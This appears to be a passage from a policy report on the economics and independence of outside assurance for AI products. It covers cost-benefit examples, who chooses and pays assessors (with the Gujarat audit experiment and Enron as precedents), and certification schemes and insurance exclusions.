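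Added sales margin is the revenue from contracts the company would not otherwise have won, minus the cost of serving those customers. Expected losses avoided are the fall in the probability of a harmful incident multiplied by its cost to the company. For example, cutting the chance of a $500,000 loss from 4% to 3% is worth $5,000. Lower premiums are savings on insurance. Saved customer reviews are the staff hours the company no longer spends answering each customer's questions about safety and security.

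On the cost side, the fee is what the developer pays the assessor. Staff time is the extra hours multiplied by their hourly cost, and computing is what the developer spends on compute for the tests. Delay is the profit permanently lost when a launch slips, excluding sales that are only postponed. Repairs are the cost of fixes the company would not otherwise have made; their benefit appears under losses avoided. The last term is the probability of a leak or damaging finding multiplied by its cost to the company.

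The rule leaves out harm to others that the company does not pay for. If a model could cause $10 billion of damage and its developer would be liable for $1 billion, the developer counts only the $1 billion, so it may reasonably decline an assessment that would be worth buying from everyone else's point of view.

### Two worked examples

The first company in the table has 30 employees and $5 million in annual revenue, and sells an AI agent that handles invoices. The second is a frontier developer considering an outside assessment of one new model. The numbers are illustrative, though some fees and computing costs are based on the public figures above.

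| | Application developer, one year | Frontier developer, one release |
|---|---|---|
| Added sales margin | $70,000 | $6.0 million |
| Expected losses avoided | $5,000 | $5.0 million |
| Lower premiums | $3,000 | $0.3 million |
| Saved customer reviews | $60,000 | $0.7 million |
| **Total benefits** | **$138,000** | **$12.0 million** |
| Fee | $35,000 | $0.5 million |
| Staff time | $50,000 | $0.6 million |
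| Computing | $2,000 | $0.4 million |
| Delay | $5,000 | $15.0 million |
| Repairs | $12,000 | $1.0 million |
| Leaks and damaging findings | $3,000 | $2.0 million |
| **Total costs** | **$107,000** | **$19.5 million** |
| **Net result** | **+$31,000** | **−$7.5 million** |

Forty customers a year send the application developer their own reviews, each of which takes 25 hours at $100 an hour. A certificate would cut 15 hours from each review, saving $60,000 a year, and would win two extra contracts worth $35,000 each after costs. Preparing for the assessment takes 500 hours. After all certification costs, the company comes out $31,000 ahead, so it should buy the certificate.

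The company would still gain $1,000 with 20 reviews a year, but it would lose $500 with 19 and $14,000 with ten. A company with few customers may therefore do better to answer their questions one by one.

Counting later years can change this result. Suppose the company gets only 12 reviews a year, but renewing the certificate takes half as many hours as earning it. The company would lose $11,000 in the first year and gain $14,000 in the second. The certificate is worth buying if the company expects to keep it and its customers for at least two years.

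For the frontier developer, the assessment would delay the launch by a week, at a cost of $15 million. It would also cut the chance of a $1 billion incident by half a percentage point, which is worth $5 million. The company would therefore be worse off even if the assessment were free.

A shorter delay reverses the result. The developer breaks even at three and a half days and gains about $1 million at three days. It should therefore give the assessor access earlier, even if that means more staff time and tests on a less finished model, because each day saved is worth more than $2 million.

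The half percentage point is the least certain number in this example, because nobody can measure how much an assessment lowers the chance of a rare disaster. If the true reduction were one and a half points, the company should accept the full week's delay. A developer that wants to skip an assessment can easily choose an estimate low enough to justify skipping it.

### Why small firms pay more for the same assurance

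Many of the costs are fixed, or nearly so. A company needs a contract, written procedures and someone to deal with the assessor whether it has 30 employees or 30,000. BSI's application fee, for example, is €6,535 for a company with ten sites (about €650 a site) and €10,890 for one with 101 sites (about €108 a site). In the example above, the total bill is 2.1% of the application developer's revenue, while a $600,000 AAL-1 audit would be 0.12% of revenue for a frontier developer with $500 million a year.

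Small firms may pay more than large ones even in absolute terms. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon estimates a basic cybersecurity self-assessment costs a small defence contractor nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. Contractors do this check themselves, so the figures exclude an outside assessor's fee, but preparing for an outside assessment involves similar work.

A lack of data can also be an obstacle. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a small organisation may serve too few people in each group to give an audit a large enough sample. If a hiring tool has screened only 60 applicants, an audit can't reliably compare its results across ethnic groups, however much the tool's maker spends. The assessor would have to use test cases or wait for more data.

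Other costs per customer fall as more customers accept the same report. The application developer's $107,000 bill comes to about $2,700 per customer if 40 customers accept the certificate, and about $270 if 400 do. These savings depend on customers accepting a common report without also sending their own questions. Assessors can also spread the cost of building a test over many clients, which Brundage and colleagues expect to lower prices over time.

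Testing costs, by contrast, recur with every model release. The frontier developer in the example spends $1.5 million per release on the fee, staff time and computing. At one major release every 110 days, that comes to about $5 million a year, not counting the cost of any delays. Application developers face similar costs on a smaller scale whenever their supplier changes the underlying model. Audits of a company's general practices can run on a fixed schedule instead. The federal draft would require two a year, compared with one in Illinois, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

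### Does assurance entrench large companies?

A common objection to requiring assurance is that large companies can absorb these fixed costs, while smaller rivals may have to leave the market or may never enter it. The German AI Association (2026) says the AI Act has imposed disproportionate burdens on start-ups and small firms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that several scholars worry the Act could slow innovation.

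Under Bauer Group's draft policy, a product that needs an outside assessment is an automatic "no-go" for the EU market. So is any product whose compliance work would cost more than 15% of three years' contribution margin (revenue minus the costs that vary with sales). This is one company's unfinished policy, so it isn't evidence of how many firms think the same way. But it shows that needing an assessment can keep a product out of a market even if no assessor has found a fault in it.

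A shortage of assessors could make audits harder for small developers to get. If a new law suddenly required many audits, large developers could outbid small ones for the few qualified teams. California business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, have called the AI auditing trade "virtually non-existent", though they were arguing against a bill at the time.

Revenue thresholds are the simplest way to spare small companies the cost of a mandatory audit. Illinois applies its audit requirement only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the federal draft uses the same threshold. The audit fee is trivial for a company above that threshold. But a threshold removes only the legal duty. A small firm's customers can still insist on a certificate, and its product can still be dangerous.

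Tiers address that last problem by matching the depth of the assessment to the risk. *Just AI Governance* suggests considering how severe the harm could be, how many people it would affect, whether a decision can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. It adds that cost alone should not excuse a company from minimum safeguards for fundamental rights. Risk is a better basis than size alone, although somebody has to judge it before deciding how thorough the assessment should be.

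Relief based on company size can be modest. The Commission proposed simpler documentation for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, and estimated that this would save each one about €2,000 a year, less than BSI charges for half a day of technical examination. The Commission's proposal to let about 7,000 more small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system could matter more, since setting up a full one is among the largest fixed costs.

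Pooled funding would spread the fee. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments either fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool, mainly to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. A pool funded mostly by large companies would also help small ones. If it covered the $35,000 fee, the application developer in the example would come out ahead even if no customer ever sent it a review, though it would still have to spend the 500 hours.

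## Who chooses, pays and checks the assessor

A certificate is worth its price only if its readers believe it. In the earlier example of the company with the invoice agent, $130,000 of the $138,000 in yearly benefits came from customers who trusted the certificate enough to sign a contract or cut their own reviews. If those customers suspected that the company picked a lenient assessor, they would keep sending their questions, and the company would have spent $107,000 for very little.

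Under the usual arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company under assessment chooses the assessor and pays the bill, which gives some reason for suspicion. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term "third-party" for assessors who have no contract with the company and classes the rest as second-party. By that definition, most in-depth testing of frontier models is second-party, including METR's unpaid work, because METR has agreements with the developers.

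### How auditee-pays weakens a report

When a developer pays its own assessor, the assessment can be biased even if nobody lies. The developer can approach several assessors and hire the one with the most lenient reputation, so a lenient report helps an assessor win future contracts. The developer can also offer a narrow scope that excludes its weak points, and an assessor who accepts may write a report that is accurate but omits them. Brundage and colleagues warn that the resulting bias can be unconscious, and that competition for clients can turn audits into rubber stamps.

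Working without a fee removes only part of the problem, because the assessor still needs access to the next model. Losing that access could hurt a nonprofit as much as losing a client hurts a firm, since donors are unlikely to keep funding an evaluator that can no longer study the leading systems. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the standard that independent evaluators wrote for themselves, cannot address this pressure.

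### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that assessors' incentives affect what they report comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from an auditor they hired and paid. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Plants paid an average of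 about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an audit at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, should have cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the researchers judged to need this kind of audit. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
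- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "back-checks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

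Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly the two groups reported. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was widest for airborne particles, where auditors reported 7% of readings as above the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors also placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

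The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining it. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of airborne particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It seldom threatened to close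 a plant, or cut off its power or water, for a reading slightly over the limit, but took such steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the average effect is somewhat uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the old system raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

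Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They caution that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

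Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. Industry, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the old system was failing, and the regulator had helped with the study from the start.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI from Gujarat is that the same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plants they audited no longer chose them or set their pay. Certification, workload limits and compulsory rotation had not been enough. Proposals to fix AI assurance through accreditation alone deserve some scepticism, since every auditor in Gujarat was already certified.

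Back-checks would be harder for AI. An engineering college can repeat a water test with the same instruments, but two AI assessors may get different results because they used different tools or budgets, even if neither was careless. A back-check could still work if the developer kept a frozen copy of the model and a second assessor re-ran a random sample of the tests with the same set-up. That would take more computing power and give one more organisation access to secrets. It also wouldn't cover judgements about a company's safety culture, because they don't rest on measurements that can be repeated.

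Gujarat also had numerical limits for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut a plant down. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing an AI evaluation are often unstated. A developer usually faces no penalty for ignoring an honest but unfavourable report, so more truthful AI assessments might not make models safer in the way that more truthful audits made plants cleaner.

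Random assignment also requires many assessors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and their work was fairly standard. An AI assessor may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work takes time to learn, which would suit frontier developers too.

### Enron and the oversight board

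The collapse of Enron led the United States to put financial auditors under supervision, while still letting companies choose their own auditor. Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work, so Andersen would have risked far more than the audit fee by refusing to sign. Andersen's staff also destroyed documents about Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its staff.

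Until July 2002, the accounting profession largely policed itself, and large firms reviewed one another's work. That month, after another huge fraud at an Andersen client, WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit supervised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects samples of their audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The Act also restricted the other services an auditor may sell to a company it audits.

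Congress moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined to require it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, argues that the system still rewards auditors for pleasing their clients.

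Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an assessor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Such a body could make leniency riskier by punishing careless work, but a developer could still look for the most lenient accredited assessor.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Several alternatives would loosen the developer's hold on the assessor. Each has a weakness of its own.

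| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The developer | The developer | The assessor wants the next contract |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers, or the developer | Several developers or donors | Large contributors can influence the fund or leave it |
| Assignment by a third party | A neutral body | Usually the developer, at a set price | The assessor may lack the right skills or the developer's trust |
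| Payment by insurers | The insurer | The insurer | Insurers have little reason to study harm they don't cover |
| Payment by customers | The customers | The customers | Each customer would rather let others pay |
| Public funding | A government | Taxpayers | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers can stay out |

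Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes paying assessors from a pooled fund. Competitors who pool money can run into antitrust law, so the plan uses a structure that reduces that risk. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which was initially run by an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute. The fund would set entry requirements for assessors, such as a record of testing models and strong internal security. The article also calls for profession-wide rules, on the grounds that money alone is not enough. Under a pooled fund, an assessor would not lose its fee over an unfavourable finding, but the developer would still decide how much the assessor may see.

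In England, a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) selects auditors for local public bodies, which is a large precedent for assignment by a third party. According to Board Agenda's *Audit woes and reform wrangles* (2018), PSAA's arrangements covered about 500 bodies under five-year contracts worth £54.5 million a year, or roughly £109,000 per body. Firms bid for a block of audits and PSAA decides which firm audits which body, so a firm can't win work by promising a particular council an easy audit. But the system still needs enough firms to want the work. Partly because too few did, England had hundreds of overdue local audits by 2023.

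Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural clients for assessors because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This arrangement works best for losses that an insurer covers in full, since insurers, like developers, have little reason to pay for studies of harm they would not be liable for. An insurer may also keep the findings to itself, since they help it set better prices than its rivals.

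Evidence from credit ratings offers some support for letting customers pay the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Investors paid one agency, and the companies themselves paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. But a report on a popular model is useful to thousands of customers, and each can wait for another to buy it. A group of large buyers, such as hospitals or banks, could overcome this by sharing the cost.

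A publicly funded assessor doesn't need the developer's money, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. CAISI, the US government's testing body, works through voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's main contact in government, not as an independent evaluator. A government that wants its own AI companies to win a technological race also has reasons to assess them leniently.

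In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The federation prefers accredited private auditors under government oversight to testing by an independent federal agency, because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode such agencies' independence and expertise.

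Of the arrangements in the table, the clearinghouse comes closest to Gujarat's reform, because the developer would control neither the choice of auditor nor the payment. Its biggest weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, whereas plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned. Developers would therefore need an incentive to join, such as customers who insisted on the clearinghouse's reports. The clearinghouse would also be an obvious target for lobbying, because a single body would be in charge of accreditation, money and assignments.

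Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Even before a law requires it, a developer that wants people to believe its reports could approve a list of assessors on security grounds, let a neutral body pick one, and pay the full fee in advance.

### How many assessors there are

Any system for assigning assessors would soon run into a shortage of people. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Brundage and colleagues expected that recruits from related fields could allow broad coverage at the lower assurance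 levels, but not yet at the highest.

Specialisation further reduces the number of assessors to choose from. A neutral body looking for an expert in biological risks or deception might find only one or two candidates, so picking between them at random would make little difference.

The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing more than 12,000 people and generating about £1 billion a year. Only 84 specialised in it. The rest included consultancies and technology companies that also sold many other services. An application developer in Britain therefore has many firms to choose from, but few of them could test whether an unreleased frontier model would help someone build a weapon.

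Training more people will take time. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cited a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the supply. It called for more investment in training students in subjects such as applied statistics.

### Ties between assessors and developers

Assessors and developers often know each other because the field is small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies reply, correctly, that the research community has always been close-knit and that people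 from leading developers are well suited to judging models, but some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing groups too close to the companies.

Funding creates further ties, even for METR, which says it takes no money from frontier developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, which include METR, grew on money from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The follow-up post criticizes AEF-1 for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and for gaps in its rules on recent employment, pending job offers, and family and friends.

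These ties don't prove that any finding was biased. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence sharply in May 2026 and disagreed with it again in November. But a hospital or an insurer can't easily tell whether friendship softened a report, and often doesn't know that a tie exists. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted the assessors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. Disclosing them would take almost no effort. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and assessors in either direction. That would help, but it would temporarily reduce the already small supply of experts.

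The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that place evaluators inside them. Those organisations should also not do other significant business with developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. The rule on other business would have kept Andersen from selling consulting to Enron while auditing it. The Forum also asks developers to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Having several evaluators may be the most practical safeguard while the field is small, because a second team with the same access can expose a lenient report.

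### Who pays if the assessor is wrong

Liability could make assessors more careful, but it is unclear how far an AI assessor would be liable to people who relied on a bad report. Courts have been cautious about holding financial auditors liable to such people. In 1931, New York's highest court refused to hold an accounting firm liable for mere negligence to a lender that had relied on its audit of another company. In 1990, Britain's House of Lords ruled that auditors generally owed no duty of care to investors who relied on a company's audited accounts when deciding whether to buy its shares. If courts treated AI assessors the same way, a hospital that relied on a published summary of an assessment would probably have no claim for negligence unless the assessor had dealt directly with the hospital.

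If assessors were fully liable, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay the damages from a major disaster, and the threat of a lawsuit might drive it out of the field or make its reports too vague to use. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited safe harbour that protects assessors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. If those conditions are weak, the safe harbour would protect careless assessors too.

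### Professional standards and accreditation

AI assessment is not yet a settled profession with its own entry requirements. In 2023, the new International Association of Algorithmic Auditors planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme (Matsakis, 2023, *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*). In 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these requirements and who should issue certificates. Some also worried that formal standards would narrow what assessors look at.

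Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, and the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues proposed would have tiers and specialty endorsements. Both proposals are sensible because someone who can audit a hiring tool may know nothing about biological weapons. Farley and Lansang (2025) go further in *AI Auditing* and argue that governments should require AI audits by professional auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor, who signed the state's two laws on AI assessors in September, also asked a group of experts whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

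The lack of agreed standards also affects the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI companies promised independent assessments. Desai objects that the accord does not say who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep the promise by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards. Desai sells accredited assurance and would gain business from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, and evaluators who don't sell such assurance have asked for similar rules on conflicts of interest.

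## Pressure from customers and insurers

Most developers haven't signed a safety accord, and few laws require them to hire an assessor. They might hire one anyway if customers wouldn't buy an unassessed product or insurers wouldn't cover it.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that competition alone can make sellers reveal their quality. If a product has no certificate, a sensible buyer assumes it is about as good as the average product without one. Sellers whose products are better than that average therefore want a certificate. Once they have one, the average quality of the remaining uncertified products falls, which gives sellers of the next-best products a reason to get certified too.

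Suppose five developers each sell an AI agent to one customer. The agents are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 a year, depending on how safely and reliably they work, but customers can't tell them apart, so they would pay the average, $60,000, for any of them. An assessor then offers a free, trustworthy certificate that states what an agent is worth. The developers of the two most valuable agents accept. The other three agents are worth $40,000 on average, so the developer of the $60,000 agent accepts too. The remaining two are worth $30,000 on average, so the developer of the $40,000 agent also accepts. Customers can then infer that the one agent without a certificate is worth $20,000.

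The result depends on the certificate being cheap and the customers being suspicious.

| Cost of the certificate | Customers | Developers that buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | All suspicious of a missing certificate | The best four |
| $15,000 | All suspicious | The best three |
| $25,000 | All suspicious | The best two |
| $45,000 | All suspicious | None |
| Free | Half suspicious | The best three |

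If the certificate costs $45,000, even the best developer would keep only $55,000 after paying for it, less than the $60,000 it gets without one. In the last row, half the customers believe a certificate but infer nothing from a missing one, so they keep paying $60,000 for an uncertified agent. The developer of the $40,000 agent can then expect $45,000 without a certificate, so it turns down even a free one. People behaved somewhat like this in laboratory experiments that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021. Players were not suspicious enough of others who withheld information, and players with bad news often withheld it.

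Weak certificates also stop this process. If a lenient assessor passes all five agents and customers can't tell its certificates from stricter ones, each agent's price returns to $60,000, and the best developer has no reason to pay for a stricter test.

The argument also assumes that the developer needs cautious customers. The maker of a free chatbot may have few, and a frontier developer whose model has a capability that no rival offers will sell to them even without third-party assurance. Even cautious customers worry mostly about harm to themselves. A bank that buys a coding agent wants to know whether the agent leaks the bank's data, but gains little from learning whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

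### What corporate buyers ask for

A large company usually sends a new software supplier a security questionnaire. For an AI agent, it might ask where the supplier stores data, what the agent can do without human approval, and how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in a document. The supplier writes the answers, so the buyer is relying on its word. A contract can give those answers more force by requiring the supplier to keep a named certificate current, give notice before it switches to another model, or admit an auditor after an incident. A bank can probably get such terms from a start-up, but is much less likely to get them from the frontier developer whose model the start-up uses.

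Most of the evidence that buyers want outside assurance comes from firms that sell it. For instance, Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says buyers increasingly include AI governance in their supplier reviews, but gives no figures. Developers' own spending on assurance is better evidence. Lovable, whose product builds software from plain-language instructions, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) interprets the announcement as an attempt to win over corporate purchasing departments.

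Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at a February 2026 workshop thought industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough, largely because the services lacked visibility. They also thought venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. Fathom wants this market to grow, so it had no reason to understate demand.

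There doesn't seem to be a good survey of AI buyers. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, conducted in February 2025 and repeated in August. The respondents led all kinds of organisations, from multinationals to start-ups, so the sample can't show how many AI buyers insist on a certificate.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An assessor checks whether the organisation has suitable policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments and a way to correct its mistakes. A company can meet the standard and still sell an agent that invents facts, because the assessor examines how the company manages the agent, not the agent's answers. DQS, a certification body, warns that meeting the standard doesn't by itself mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act.

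The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It applies to a stated scope, which may be a single division or product line, so a buyer should check that the scope includes the product on offer.

The US accreditation body ANAB approved the first American assessor for this work in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an assessor that got its own approval the following May. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard written specifically for these assessors, came out only in July 2025 (iTeh Standards, 2025). Buyers may therefore want to check whether an older certificate has since been through an audit under the newer rules.

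There seems to be no reliable public count of organizations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. A personal reference guide, *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among them. In *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, BDO, an accounting and advisory firm that sells help with the standard, describes certification as less common among companies that use AI only internally. This is consistent with companies getting certified mainly to satisfy customers.

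### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent instead of the whole organisation. Its 51 requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. According to Schellman, an authorised assessor, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the developer's policies and safeguards and help close them. They then test the agent with simulated attacks and check for false statements, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an authorised assessor audits the evidence.

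An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a certified maker of customer service agents. The voice AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. A buyer would learn more from the number and severity of the failures.

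AIUC has an unusual number of roles, since it runs the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants prepare, tests their agents and insures certified agents. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 assessors can be accredited by a separate body such as ANAB. Schellman emphasises that it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, but the evidence it audits includes tests by AIUC, which also helps clients prepare for them.

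Stan sees the insurance as a strength because it requires someone to be willing to lose money if the controls fail. This is a good argument to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses. If the insurers at Lloyd's of London bear most of the losses, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with those insurers.

No public total seems to exist for AIUC-1 either, but at least eight companies are known to hold the certification. KPMG, which has a certified agent of its own, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. ElevenLabs is also certified, as is Fieldguide, which makes AI tools for auditors (CPA Practice Advisor, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). The most recent is BlackLine, a financial software company (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None of the eight is a leading frontier developer, and most sell to businesses that handle confidential records,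 money or code.

AIUC-1 also has a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies, according to KPMG. They could demand the certificate from their suppliers, though joining the consortium doesn't oblige them to. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud suppliers. This makes a missing certificate easier to notice, which the disclosure argument depends on.

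### The accountants' offering

On 19 October 2026, CPA Practice Advisor reported the joint offering of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA and AIUC describe the offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The offering could spread quickly because corporate customers already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, and a supplier could add its agents to an examination it has to arrange anyway. Fieldguide, for example, already had a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it obtained AIUC-1. The offering also combines two kinds of expertise. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, and that neither group is automatically qualified to judge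 everything. It is too early to tell how many developers will buy the offering.

### Government purchasing

Governments can require assurance from suppliers without passing a new law. US federal agencies generally need an authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, before they use a cloud service, and the process normally involves a review by an accredited outside assessor. The same rules cover cloud-based AI products. The assessor checks the security of the service, such as who has access and how the company encrypts data, but not whether the model gives dangerous advice.

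In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain certain documents from suppliers of large language models, including acceptable-use policies and model or system cards. The suppliers write these documents, so the requirement produces disclosure without independent checking. If federal buyers also demanded an outside test of the model's behaviour, they could put real pressure on frontier developers, several of which want government contracts. No general rule seems to require such a test yet.

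### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so a company could claim for an AI-related loss much as it would for any other. The industry calls this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026, *Insurance Journal*) compares it with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers excluded those losses and then built a large market in separate cyber policies.

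In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. (It is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001.) Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes from a company's general liability cover:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes claims such as defamation.
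- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim in which AI was only one of several causes.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are records of filings, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that this might not become clear until policies came up for renewal.

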